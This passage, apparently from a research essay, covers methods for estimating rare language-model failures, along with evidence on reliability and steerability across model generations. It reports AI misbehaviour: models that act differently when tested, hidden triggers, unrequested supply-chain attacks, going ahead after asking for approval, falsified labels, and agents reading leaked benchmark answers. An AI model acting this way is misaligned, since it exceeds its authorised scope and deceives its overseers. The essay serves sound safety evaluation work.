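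To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends only on R, the true probability divided by the estimate:

penalty = R − ln R − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. By this measure, both input searches did better than quadratic logit decomposition. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve to the target token's margin over its rivals, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

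An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't know those probabilities in practice. They designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On the same models and tokens, they found that the input searches often returned zero for the rarest events.

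They also tested a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. When overestimates and underestimates had roughly equal penalties, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and performed about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates had a much larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

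Parulekar and Liu suggest that cautious auditors of catastrophic risks might prefer the method that overestimates failure probabilities. I think the case for this is weak without further evidence, because a method that overestimates on these small models won't necessarily do so on a larger one. A cautious tester would do better with an upper confidence bound, if the method provides one.

Splitting can reach activations that no real text would produce, and its estimate depends on an assumed distribution of activations. The researchers therefore present it as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to certify a model.

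Despite these problems, ARC remains more interested in activations than in input search. Developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate came from input search, this would essentially be ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. Training on an estimate from activations might also reduce failures for which nobody can find an input.

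### How far to trust the estimates

Researchers have checked estimates of the lowest probabilities only on the smallest models. Wu and Hilton could test estimates down to one in a billion because their models were small enough to run billions of times. Even then, their reference value for the rarest events is based on about four occurrences, with a relative standard error of 48%. The other studies used larger models and checked estimates only down to around one in 10,000.

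That isn't low enough for a popular product. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

Most of the behaviours are also very different from disobedience. Wrong next tokens, hard-to-read stories and very long answers are convenient for developing methods because they are easy to score. The harmful answers studied by Angell and colleagues are closer to a failure of steerability, but they were single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. An agent might disobey only after dozens of steps, and the weights would then depend on everything it had written so far.

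Better sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, and it can make the failures the judge misses even harder to notice, because a method that concentrates on flagged outputs tends to sample unflagged ones less often.

None of these methods can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has defined. Ordinary samples are more useful for finding new kinds of failure, because people can read them and look for anything unexpected, as OpenAI's researchers did with real conversations. A proposal built to produce one kind of failure would be poorly suited to finding another. Weighted ensemble sampling partly avoids this problem because its text comes from the original model. Testers can rescore the same samples under a new definition of failure and still get an unbiased estimate, though it may be imprecise.

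## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Importance sampling and splitting work by producing failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that this may be dangerous even during a test if the failures are severe. Another option is to run a small test in which nothing goes wrong, measure how close each query came to causing a failure, and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

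The method starts with each query's failure probability q, also called its elicitation probability. A query with a q of one in 10,000 and a query with a q of one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single run, but the first is a much stronger warning. Jones and colleagues take the highest values of q in the test, fit a line to how they grow with the number of queries, and extend the line.

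### Why the highest values follow a pattern

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Engineers use it with a few decades of river records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Suppose we make n independent draws from one distribution, and F(x) is the chance that a single draw is at most x. The highest draw is at most x only if all n draws are, so the probability that it is at most x is F(x)^n. The highest draw tends to increase with n, but for many distributions, if we shift and rescale it to compensate, its distribution approaches a fixed limit G.

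Very few shapes are possible. The maximum of m × n draws is also the maximum of m smaller maxima, each taken over n draws. Both descriptions must lead to the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch:

G(x)^m = G(αx + β), where α and β depend only on m.

Only three families of curves satisfy this for every m. Maxima tend to a Fréchet distribution if the tail is heavy, as with a power law, and to a Weibull distribution if the values approach a fixed upper limit in a regular way. For many tails in between, including those of the normal and exponential distributions, they tend to a Gumbel distribution, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Raising this to the power m gives

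G(x)^m = exp(−m · e^(−x)) = G(x − ln m).

Taking m times as many draws shifts the distribution of the maximum up by ln m without changing its shape. If the danger of the worst query follows this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises that danger by the same amount.

### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

A probability can't keep rising in equal steps, because it can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each q into a score that has no upper or lower limit:

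ψ = −ln(−ln q).

A q of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a q of one half has a score of 0.37. The method assumes that the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially among the highest scores, as it does in the tail of a Gumbel distribution:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

To find a and b, the tester ranks the scores and fits a straight line to the ten highest by least squares. By a standard convention, the i-th highest of m scores counts as one that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

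ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The formula in the paper has the wrong sign before b.) Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The reason to expect a Gumbel tail here is an analogy with model training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, its prediction error falls along a predictable curve. Searching more queries for the most harmful one is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail has this shape.

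In an invented example, a tester has measured q for 1,000 queries. The fitted line puts q at one in a million for the 1-in-100 query and at one in 10,000 for the 1-in-1,000 query. The two scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51 and the score is −1.41, so q is 1.7%. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

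The forecast is very sensitive to the upper end of the line. If noise in the test had put the 1-in-1,000 query at three in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.27%, and if it had put that query at three in 10,000, the forecast would be 6.1%.

The same line gives forecasts of different quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest q among the n queries, here about 1.7%. It matters most when someone can find that query and repeat it.
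- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose q exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has a q above 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries runs once, or 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ). In the example, the overall failure rate is about 1.3 per million queries, so the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 12%.

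The aggregate risk is seven times the worst-query risk because many queries each add a little risk. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They sent these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. Sampling enough answers to measure each q would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly used a proxy. They chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the model's probability of writing exactly that sentence, or one key word in it.

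They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they reached 500,000 queries by drawing some more than once. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

In the second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions that tested for misaligned actions (seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere). It answered under about 100,000 different system instructions, which gave it roles such as sales or medical assistant. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

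| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For misuse, 72% of the worst-query risk forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points because the proxy probabilities were tiny.

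Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. This covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. 100,000 queries allow only one such split for each pairing of substance and model, so with 19 substances and four models, the figure is based on at most 76 forecasts.

Jones and colleagues claim their forecasts are accurate over up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. Their longest extrapolation for worst-query risk, from 100 queries to 90,000 (a factor of 900), had an average error of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. The claim is fair if "accurate" means usually right to within a factor of ten or so. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, since that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but they have not tested this.

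The line's advantage over the bell curve was smaller on the questions where a forecast would be most useful, those where no system instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. On these questions, the average absolute error was 14 percentage points with the line and 18 with the bell curve. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence about what an agent would do when it is actually ordered to stop.

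The forecasts did help with deciding whether to spend a fixed red-teaming budget on many queries generated by a cheap model or fewer generated by a better one. They identified the more effective option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. They were right in 79% of the cases where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Replacing the proxies

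The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest q rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

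But 100 answers can't distinguish a q of one in a million from zero. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead, which cover any harmful answer. They took the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier, put a random 30% in a test set, and used it to forecast the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a q of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

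1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if five of about 2,318 test queries exceed the threshold, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The forecasts closely matched the results on the remaining queries. Angell and colleagues also claim that their estimates can predict average harm on unseen queries, but they present results only for the worst case.

This is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The "unseen" set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request had rewordings in both sets. The formula also uses the observed distribution without extending its tail, so if no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the extrapolation method, which would remove both the crude proxies and this limit, but they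 did not try it.

### Noise and curvature

The method needs enough data from the tail, and ten scores is a small sample. With 100 test queries, the ten highest scores are the top 10%, which may not be extreme enough to show how the far end of the tail behaves. In the misuse tests, the average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

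Schwarzer and Niekum show that part of the remaining error is noise that would affect any model. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies from test to test and averages about 1 in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. This tends to make the line too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why only 34% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were too low, compared with 72% of the bell curve's forecasts. A tester can remove the bias by using a different convention for assigning rarity, but the random variation remains.

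Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. Even if the maxima tend to a Gumbel distribution, the tail may not follow a straight line over several orders of magnitude. If the scores follow a normal distribution, for example, a line through the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 scores predicts a 1-in-100,000 score that only about one query in 515,000 reaches, so the forecast is too high. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low, which is more dangerous. Either error can grow with the distance of the extrapolation, so good results at 90,000 queries are limited evidence about forecasts for a billion.

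### A change in the queries

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so only the number of queries changed. In real use, the mix of queries also changes, because people find new uses for a model and attackers adapt their queries to its answers. A developer can take test queries from recent conversations, as in deployment simulation, but those conversations don't include attacks developed later.

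Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still have very different tails once the deployment is large enough. They also tested a larger difference between test and deployment, using a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error was about 4.5 times as large. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates changed greatly with the source of the prompts, and they likewise treat a tail probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together.

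### A trigger missing from the test

Anthropic compares its method to measuring the temperature of a lake at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature deeper down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer don't show the drop.

Suppose the model in the invented example also has a hidden trigger, an unusual combination of words that appears in one query in 20,000 and makes the model fail every time. A test with 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query. In that case the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast are the same as before. But 100,000 deployment queries will contain, on average, five queries with the trigger.

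| Over 100,000 queries | Forecast | With the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7% | 100%, if a trigger occurs (99% likely) |
| Queries with q above 10% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.13 | 5.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 12% | 99% |

The 1,000 scores contain no information about the trigger, so checking how well the line fits, putting a confidence interval around it, or using a better formula wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. The test would need about 60,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. Failures are even harder to forecast for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because a larger test of the same kind might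 never include the condition under which it fails.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password game so that a small test would usually miss rare attacks that were likely to appear in deployment. Attacks optimized against the model made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. The forecasts were usually too low, as the researchers intended.

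The same error occurred with prompts from real users. The test used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of just 2,050 prompts. The two sets came from a random split of the same prompts, so a change in users' behaviour can't explain the error. The eleven results are not independent, since the models belong to only two families and answered prompts from the same dataset, but they show that the problem isn't confined to artificial examples.

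Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without it, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so it offers little protection against a trigger that nobody has found.

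## Why successive model generations look different under different measures

Forecasts like these cover one model at a time. Developers also want to know whether each new generation is more steerable than the last, and the answer can depend on how they summarize the results.

In the invented example below, each model is equally likely to fail on every prompt, and use grows 100-fold with each generation.

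| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per run | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Mean compliance rate | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 92% | 99% |
| Attack success within 1,000 attempts | about 100% | about 100% | 63% |
| Uses | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The failure rate falls by a factor of ten with each generation, so progress is steady by that measure. Mean compliance rises by 9 points and then by 0.9, which looks like a slowdown. Pass^8 rises by 49 points and then by 7. A security team that gives its attackers 1,000 attempts sees no progress until the third generation, and anyone who counts incidents sees ten times as many with each release.

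### Formulas that bend a trend

When q, the chance of failure in a single run, is small, the chance of at least one failure in k runs is close to 1 − e^(−kq), so it depends almost entirely on kq. If kq is far above 1, failure is nearly certain and a better model makes no visible difference. If kq is far below 1, the chance of failure falls in proportion to q. Most of the visible change happens when q is near 1/k, which is one in eight for pass^8 and one in 1,000 for the attacker in the table.

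A tenfold fall in q can therefore change the same measure by very different amounts. If q drops from 0.26% to 0.026%, attack success within 1,000 attempts falls from about 92% to 23%. Between the first two generations in the table, attack success falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made an earlier argument of this kind. Other researchers had reported that some abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, but many of their tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all of a ten-token answer right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, that score rises from 0.1% to 35% to 90%.

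When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics. Pass^k has the same mathematical form as a score that requires all ten tokens of an answer to be correct, with k trials in place of the ten tokens. The argument also applies to plateaus, since pass^k can stay nearly flat while a model improves, until the failure rate per trial, q, gets close to 1/k.

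Wei (2023) replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often care about the strict metric. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and an answer that is merely close is no use. The same is true of attacks. If an attacker has 1,000 attempts, a fall from 100% to 63% in the chance that at least one succeeds is a real change in risk. The model improved just as much in the previous generation, but that improvement gave no benefit against this attacker.

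Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smooth metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that sudden abilities are impossible. A tester has to look at the failure probabilities as well as the summary to tell a real jump from an artefact of the metric.

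### Changes in spread, use and test prompts

The example also assumed that failures stay evenly spread. Suppose instead that an old model always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while its successor fails 10% of the time on every prompt. Mean compliance rises from 80% to 90%, but pass^8 falls from 80% to 43%. The failure probability on the worst prompt falls from 100% to 10%. Whether the old model or its successor is better depends on how people use them, as with models A and B.

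If a model's failure rate halves while its use triples, the total number of failures still rises by 50%. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a limit at each step does so in about 1% of ten-step tasks and 9.5% of 100-step tasks. A newer agent that takes on longer work may therefore break limits in more of its tasks, even if it is no more likely to break one at each step.

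Selecting test prompts for difficulty can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and a tester collects the prompts on which it failed in a single run. The old model's score on this collection is 0% because the tester kept only its failures. A new model with the same failure probabilities would score 99%. This selection effect may help explain why OpenAI's hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only 54% of cases, compared with 92% for simulated deployment.

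Attackers improve as well, as the results from the two versions of Shade showed. A developer who tests each model against the strongest attacker available might publish the same success rate every year, even if each model resists last year's attacker far better than its predecessor did. If the attacks stay fixed, the scores can overstate progress, because developers can train new models against attacks they already know. And when developers retire a benchmark because their models have reached the maximum score, later models have no scores on it to compare with those of earlier ones.

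### The Princeton reliability study

The best-known evidence that one kind of measure lags behind another comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. Their preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version, from 2026, covers 15 models released over 24 months. They gave agents built on these models the 26 corrected airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

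The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | Change across model generations |
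|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs stay the same over repeated runs | Little |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded, relative to normal accuracy | Near the maximum, except for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines both | Matching improved, ranking didn't improve consistently |
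| Safety (2) | Share of tasks without a broken constraint, and severity when one is broken | Fewer violations in recent models |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the combined predictability score. The researchers report safety separately because, if it were included, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% could still get a high average.

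The study found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark (GAIA) and one-seventh as fast on the customer service benchmark (τ-bench). The final version of the study describes almost no reliability gains on GAIA and moderate gains on τ-bench, so the two ratios may be swapped.

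In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. Kahn puts the best overall score at the time of the post at 85%, so the line must have risen by about five points a year. The researchers don't believe this extrapolation. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, which is the pattern in the three-generation table.

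Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* adds newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them are clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The same update fixed several faults in the GAIA setup. Agents had been able to open a file with the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of them. If newer agents were better at finding these answers, the leak would have exaggerated the rise in accuracy. Other faults had the opposite effect, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every spreadsheet task. Princeton says the general trend still holds.

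### How the metrics treat accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that an agent doesn't score as more reliable just because it is more accurate. Robustness, for example, is a ratio, so an agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when tools fail scores 0.75, the same as one whose accuracy drops from 40% to 30%. They did this because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as models A and B do.

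The researchers accept that measuring reliability separately from capability would be unnecessary for an agent that never fails, but they argue that current agents are far from that point. In the blog post, they suggest that reliability would stop being a problem in high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy.

The outcome consistency metric had the most serious fault. The preprint's formula divided the variance of the results on each task by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. Because the two variances were calculated using different conventions, the ratio with five runs was 5/4 for every task with mixed results. This gave a score of −1/4, and the researchers' code replaced negative scores with zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored zero, the same as a task with two or three. Only tasks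 with five successes or five failures scored 1, so the average score was the share of such tasks.

This is visible in an older table, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, where every outcome-consistency score is a multiple of 1/26. The scores of 0.69 and 0.31 discussed earlier for two agents on these tasks are 18/26 and 8/26. After four readers independently reported the mistake, the researchers replaced the formula with

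outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. In the preprint, outcome consistency ranged from about 30% to 75%. On the current tracker it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

The new formula is still awkward for measuring progress, because a model that never succeeds on a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1 again. An improving series of models may therefore become less consistent before becoming more consistent. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.20 on average with five runs, because chance produces uneven splits between successes and failures. With many runs, its score would approach zero.

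Predictability has the opposite problem because it depends directly on accuracy. The version used in the overall score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1). For an agent that always reports 100% confidence, this equals its accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence gains 0.8 points of predictability for every point of accuracy.

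Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, and an agent with ten more points of accuracy scores about 2.6 points higher on reliability. Predictability alone accounts for roughly three quarters of that association. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, had asked the researchers to check for overlap between their metrics and questioned the equal weights. The overlap with accuracy is a further reason for caution. Without it, the reliability score would probably have lagged even further behind accuracy.

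How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. From the least to the most accurate agent on the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.85, about a quarter as many points. Over the same range, the failure rate falls 4.2-fold and one minus reliability falls 2.1-fold, so on a logarithmic scale reliability improves about half as much as accuracy. The logarithmic comparison is rough at best, because reliability is an average of three different scores and one minus that average isn't a failure probability.

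### Whether pass^k shows the same lag

The corrected formula makes it possible to calculate pass^2 from the published scores. Since (2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), outcome consistency gives the average of p̂(1 − p̂) over tasks. With K runs per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^2 for one task is

p̂ − [K/(K − 1)] · p̂(1 − p̂).

Averaging over tasks with K = 5 gives

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) · (1 − outcome consistency).

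If outcome consistency stays the same from one generation to the next, pass^2 rises by as many points as accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives each agent's accuracy and outcome consistency, and the last column below shows the formula's result for four of them.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 7.9% |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 21.3% |
| 62.8% | 0.60 | 50.3% |
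| 79.2% | 0.84 | 74.2% |

The first and last agents are equally consistent, but one usually fails both runs and the other usually succeeds in both. Across all 15 agents on GAIA, a 10-point increase in accuracy is associated with an increase of about 10.4 points in pass^2, so pass^2 computed from the same runs doesn't show the lag.

Calculating pass^k for larger values of k requires the results for each task. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which seems to use the old formula, gives an accuracy of 67.7% on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.538. These figures match 88 successes in 130 runs, with the same result in all five runs on 14 of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.2 must have succeeded in all five runs on at least 8 of those 14 tasks, because the 12 mixed tasks can account for at most 48 successes. Its pass^5 is therefore between 31% and 54%, and the consistency score doesn't narrow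 that range further.

The researchers may still be right about consistency. They report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. This means that many agents that can do a task still can't do it every time. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. But repeated failure also counts as consistent, so the consistency metric can't show whether newer agents are more likely to obey an order to stop.

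The study's closest measure of steerability is the compliance metric in the safety group, which the overall score leaves out. GPT-4o checked each τ-bench run for violations such as changing a booking without authorization, skipping an identity check or letting a customer talk the agent out of a policy. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations in recent models. On the tracker, compliance is 0.67 for the least accurate agent and 0.99 for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation, and many are probably arithmetic mistakes rather than disobedience. Still, the study is not evidence that obedience to limits has stalled.

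The estimates for individual models are too rough to compare two recent models whose compliance rates are both above 90%. GPT-5.2's compliance score of 0.923 is equivalent to complying on 24 of the 26 airline tasks, and if each task counts as one observation, the standard error is about five percentage points.

### Opposite trends in attacks and misbehaviour

Developers appear to be reducing their models' vulnerability to prompt injection at different speeds. On the first version of the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, attack success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, it fell only from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published all four figures.

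All four models faced the same fixed attacks, so the difference in attack success rates between the two developers is fairly convincing. The difference in how quickly their models improved from one generation to the next is less convincing. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so if attacks in one scenario went from always succeeding to never succeeding, the average success rate would fall by 3.6 points, which is about the size of Claude's whole improvement. The 0.8-point change between OpenAI's models is too small to show whether the newer model is better, worse or the same. "One generation" may also represent a different amount of time or effort at each company.

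Comparisons between Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, differ even on the direction of change. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and OpenAI's classifiers for blocking dangerous cyber activity were switched off.

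| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Looking for a way around a barrier in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Unrequested supply-chain attacks in a simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest equal number of runs per model that would produce both percentages is 48, with 3 and 14 attacks. Even with so few runs, the difference would be about three standard errors.

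A more serious complication is that the rate of completed attacks is the product of two others:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed.

If Sol had tried as often as Astra but usually lacked the skill to finish, Astra's greater ability could entirely explain the figures. Greater ability would still make Astra more dangerous when it exceeds its instructions, but it wouldn't mean that Astra exceeds them more often. Counting attempts as well as completions would separate the two explanations.

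Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't only one of ability. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings that appear in OpenAI's own system card. In some of the independent tests, Astra asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. A model that does this has recognized that it needs approval, so its failure to wait is hard to attribute to a lack of understanding.

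OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be right, because they come from very different tasks. OpenAI used everyday coding tasks from its own staff, where an attack on outsiders would rarely look like a useful shortcut. AISI's simulation made such an attack possible. Astra's rate of serious flags was about 0.07 percentage points lower than Sol's in the coding tasks but 22.9 points higher in AISI's simulation. If both results carried over to real use, Astra would have the higher overall rate only if more than about one task in 320 offered the kind of opportunity AISI created. That seems unlikely in ordinary office use, so Astra may well have a lower mean failure rate there. But this calculation gives an attack on outside software the same weight as any other serious flag.

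### What a fair comparison needs

To compare generations, a tester should run old and new models on the same prompts, with the same instructions, tools, judge and definition of failure. Safeguards should also match, because the difference between a model tested without its classifiers and a finished product with them can be larger than the difference between two generations.

Using the same prompts for both models also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model always fails on 10% of prompts and the new one always fails on half of those. If the tester draws a separate sample of 1,000 prompts for each model, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. With one shared sample of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.7 points, because prompts on which both models behave alike add no noise to the difference.

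The prompts used to compare an old model with a new one shouldn't come only from the old model's failures. If testers want to include hard cases, it is safer to use new ones that neither model helped select and to add a random sample from real use. When a benchmark needs replacing, testers should run at least one model on both versions. Opus 5 was run on both versions of the IPI benchmark, so its higher attack success rate on the second version didn't come from a change of model.

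Tracking how well successive models resist attacks requires both a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive attacker, because the two provide different information. The adaptive attacker should have the same budget against every model and be able to practise on the model it is attacking.

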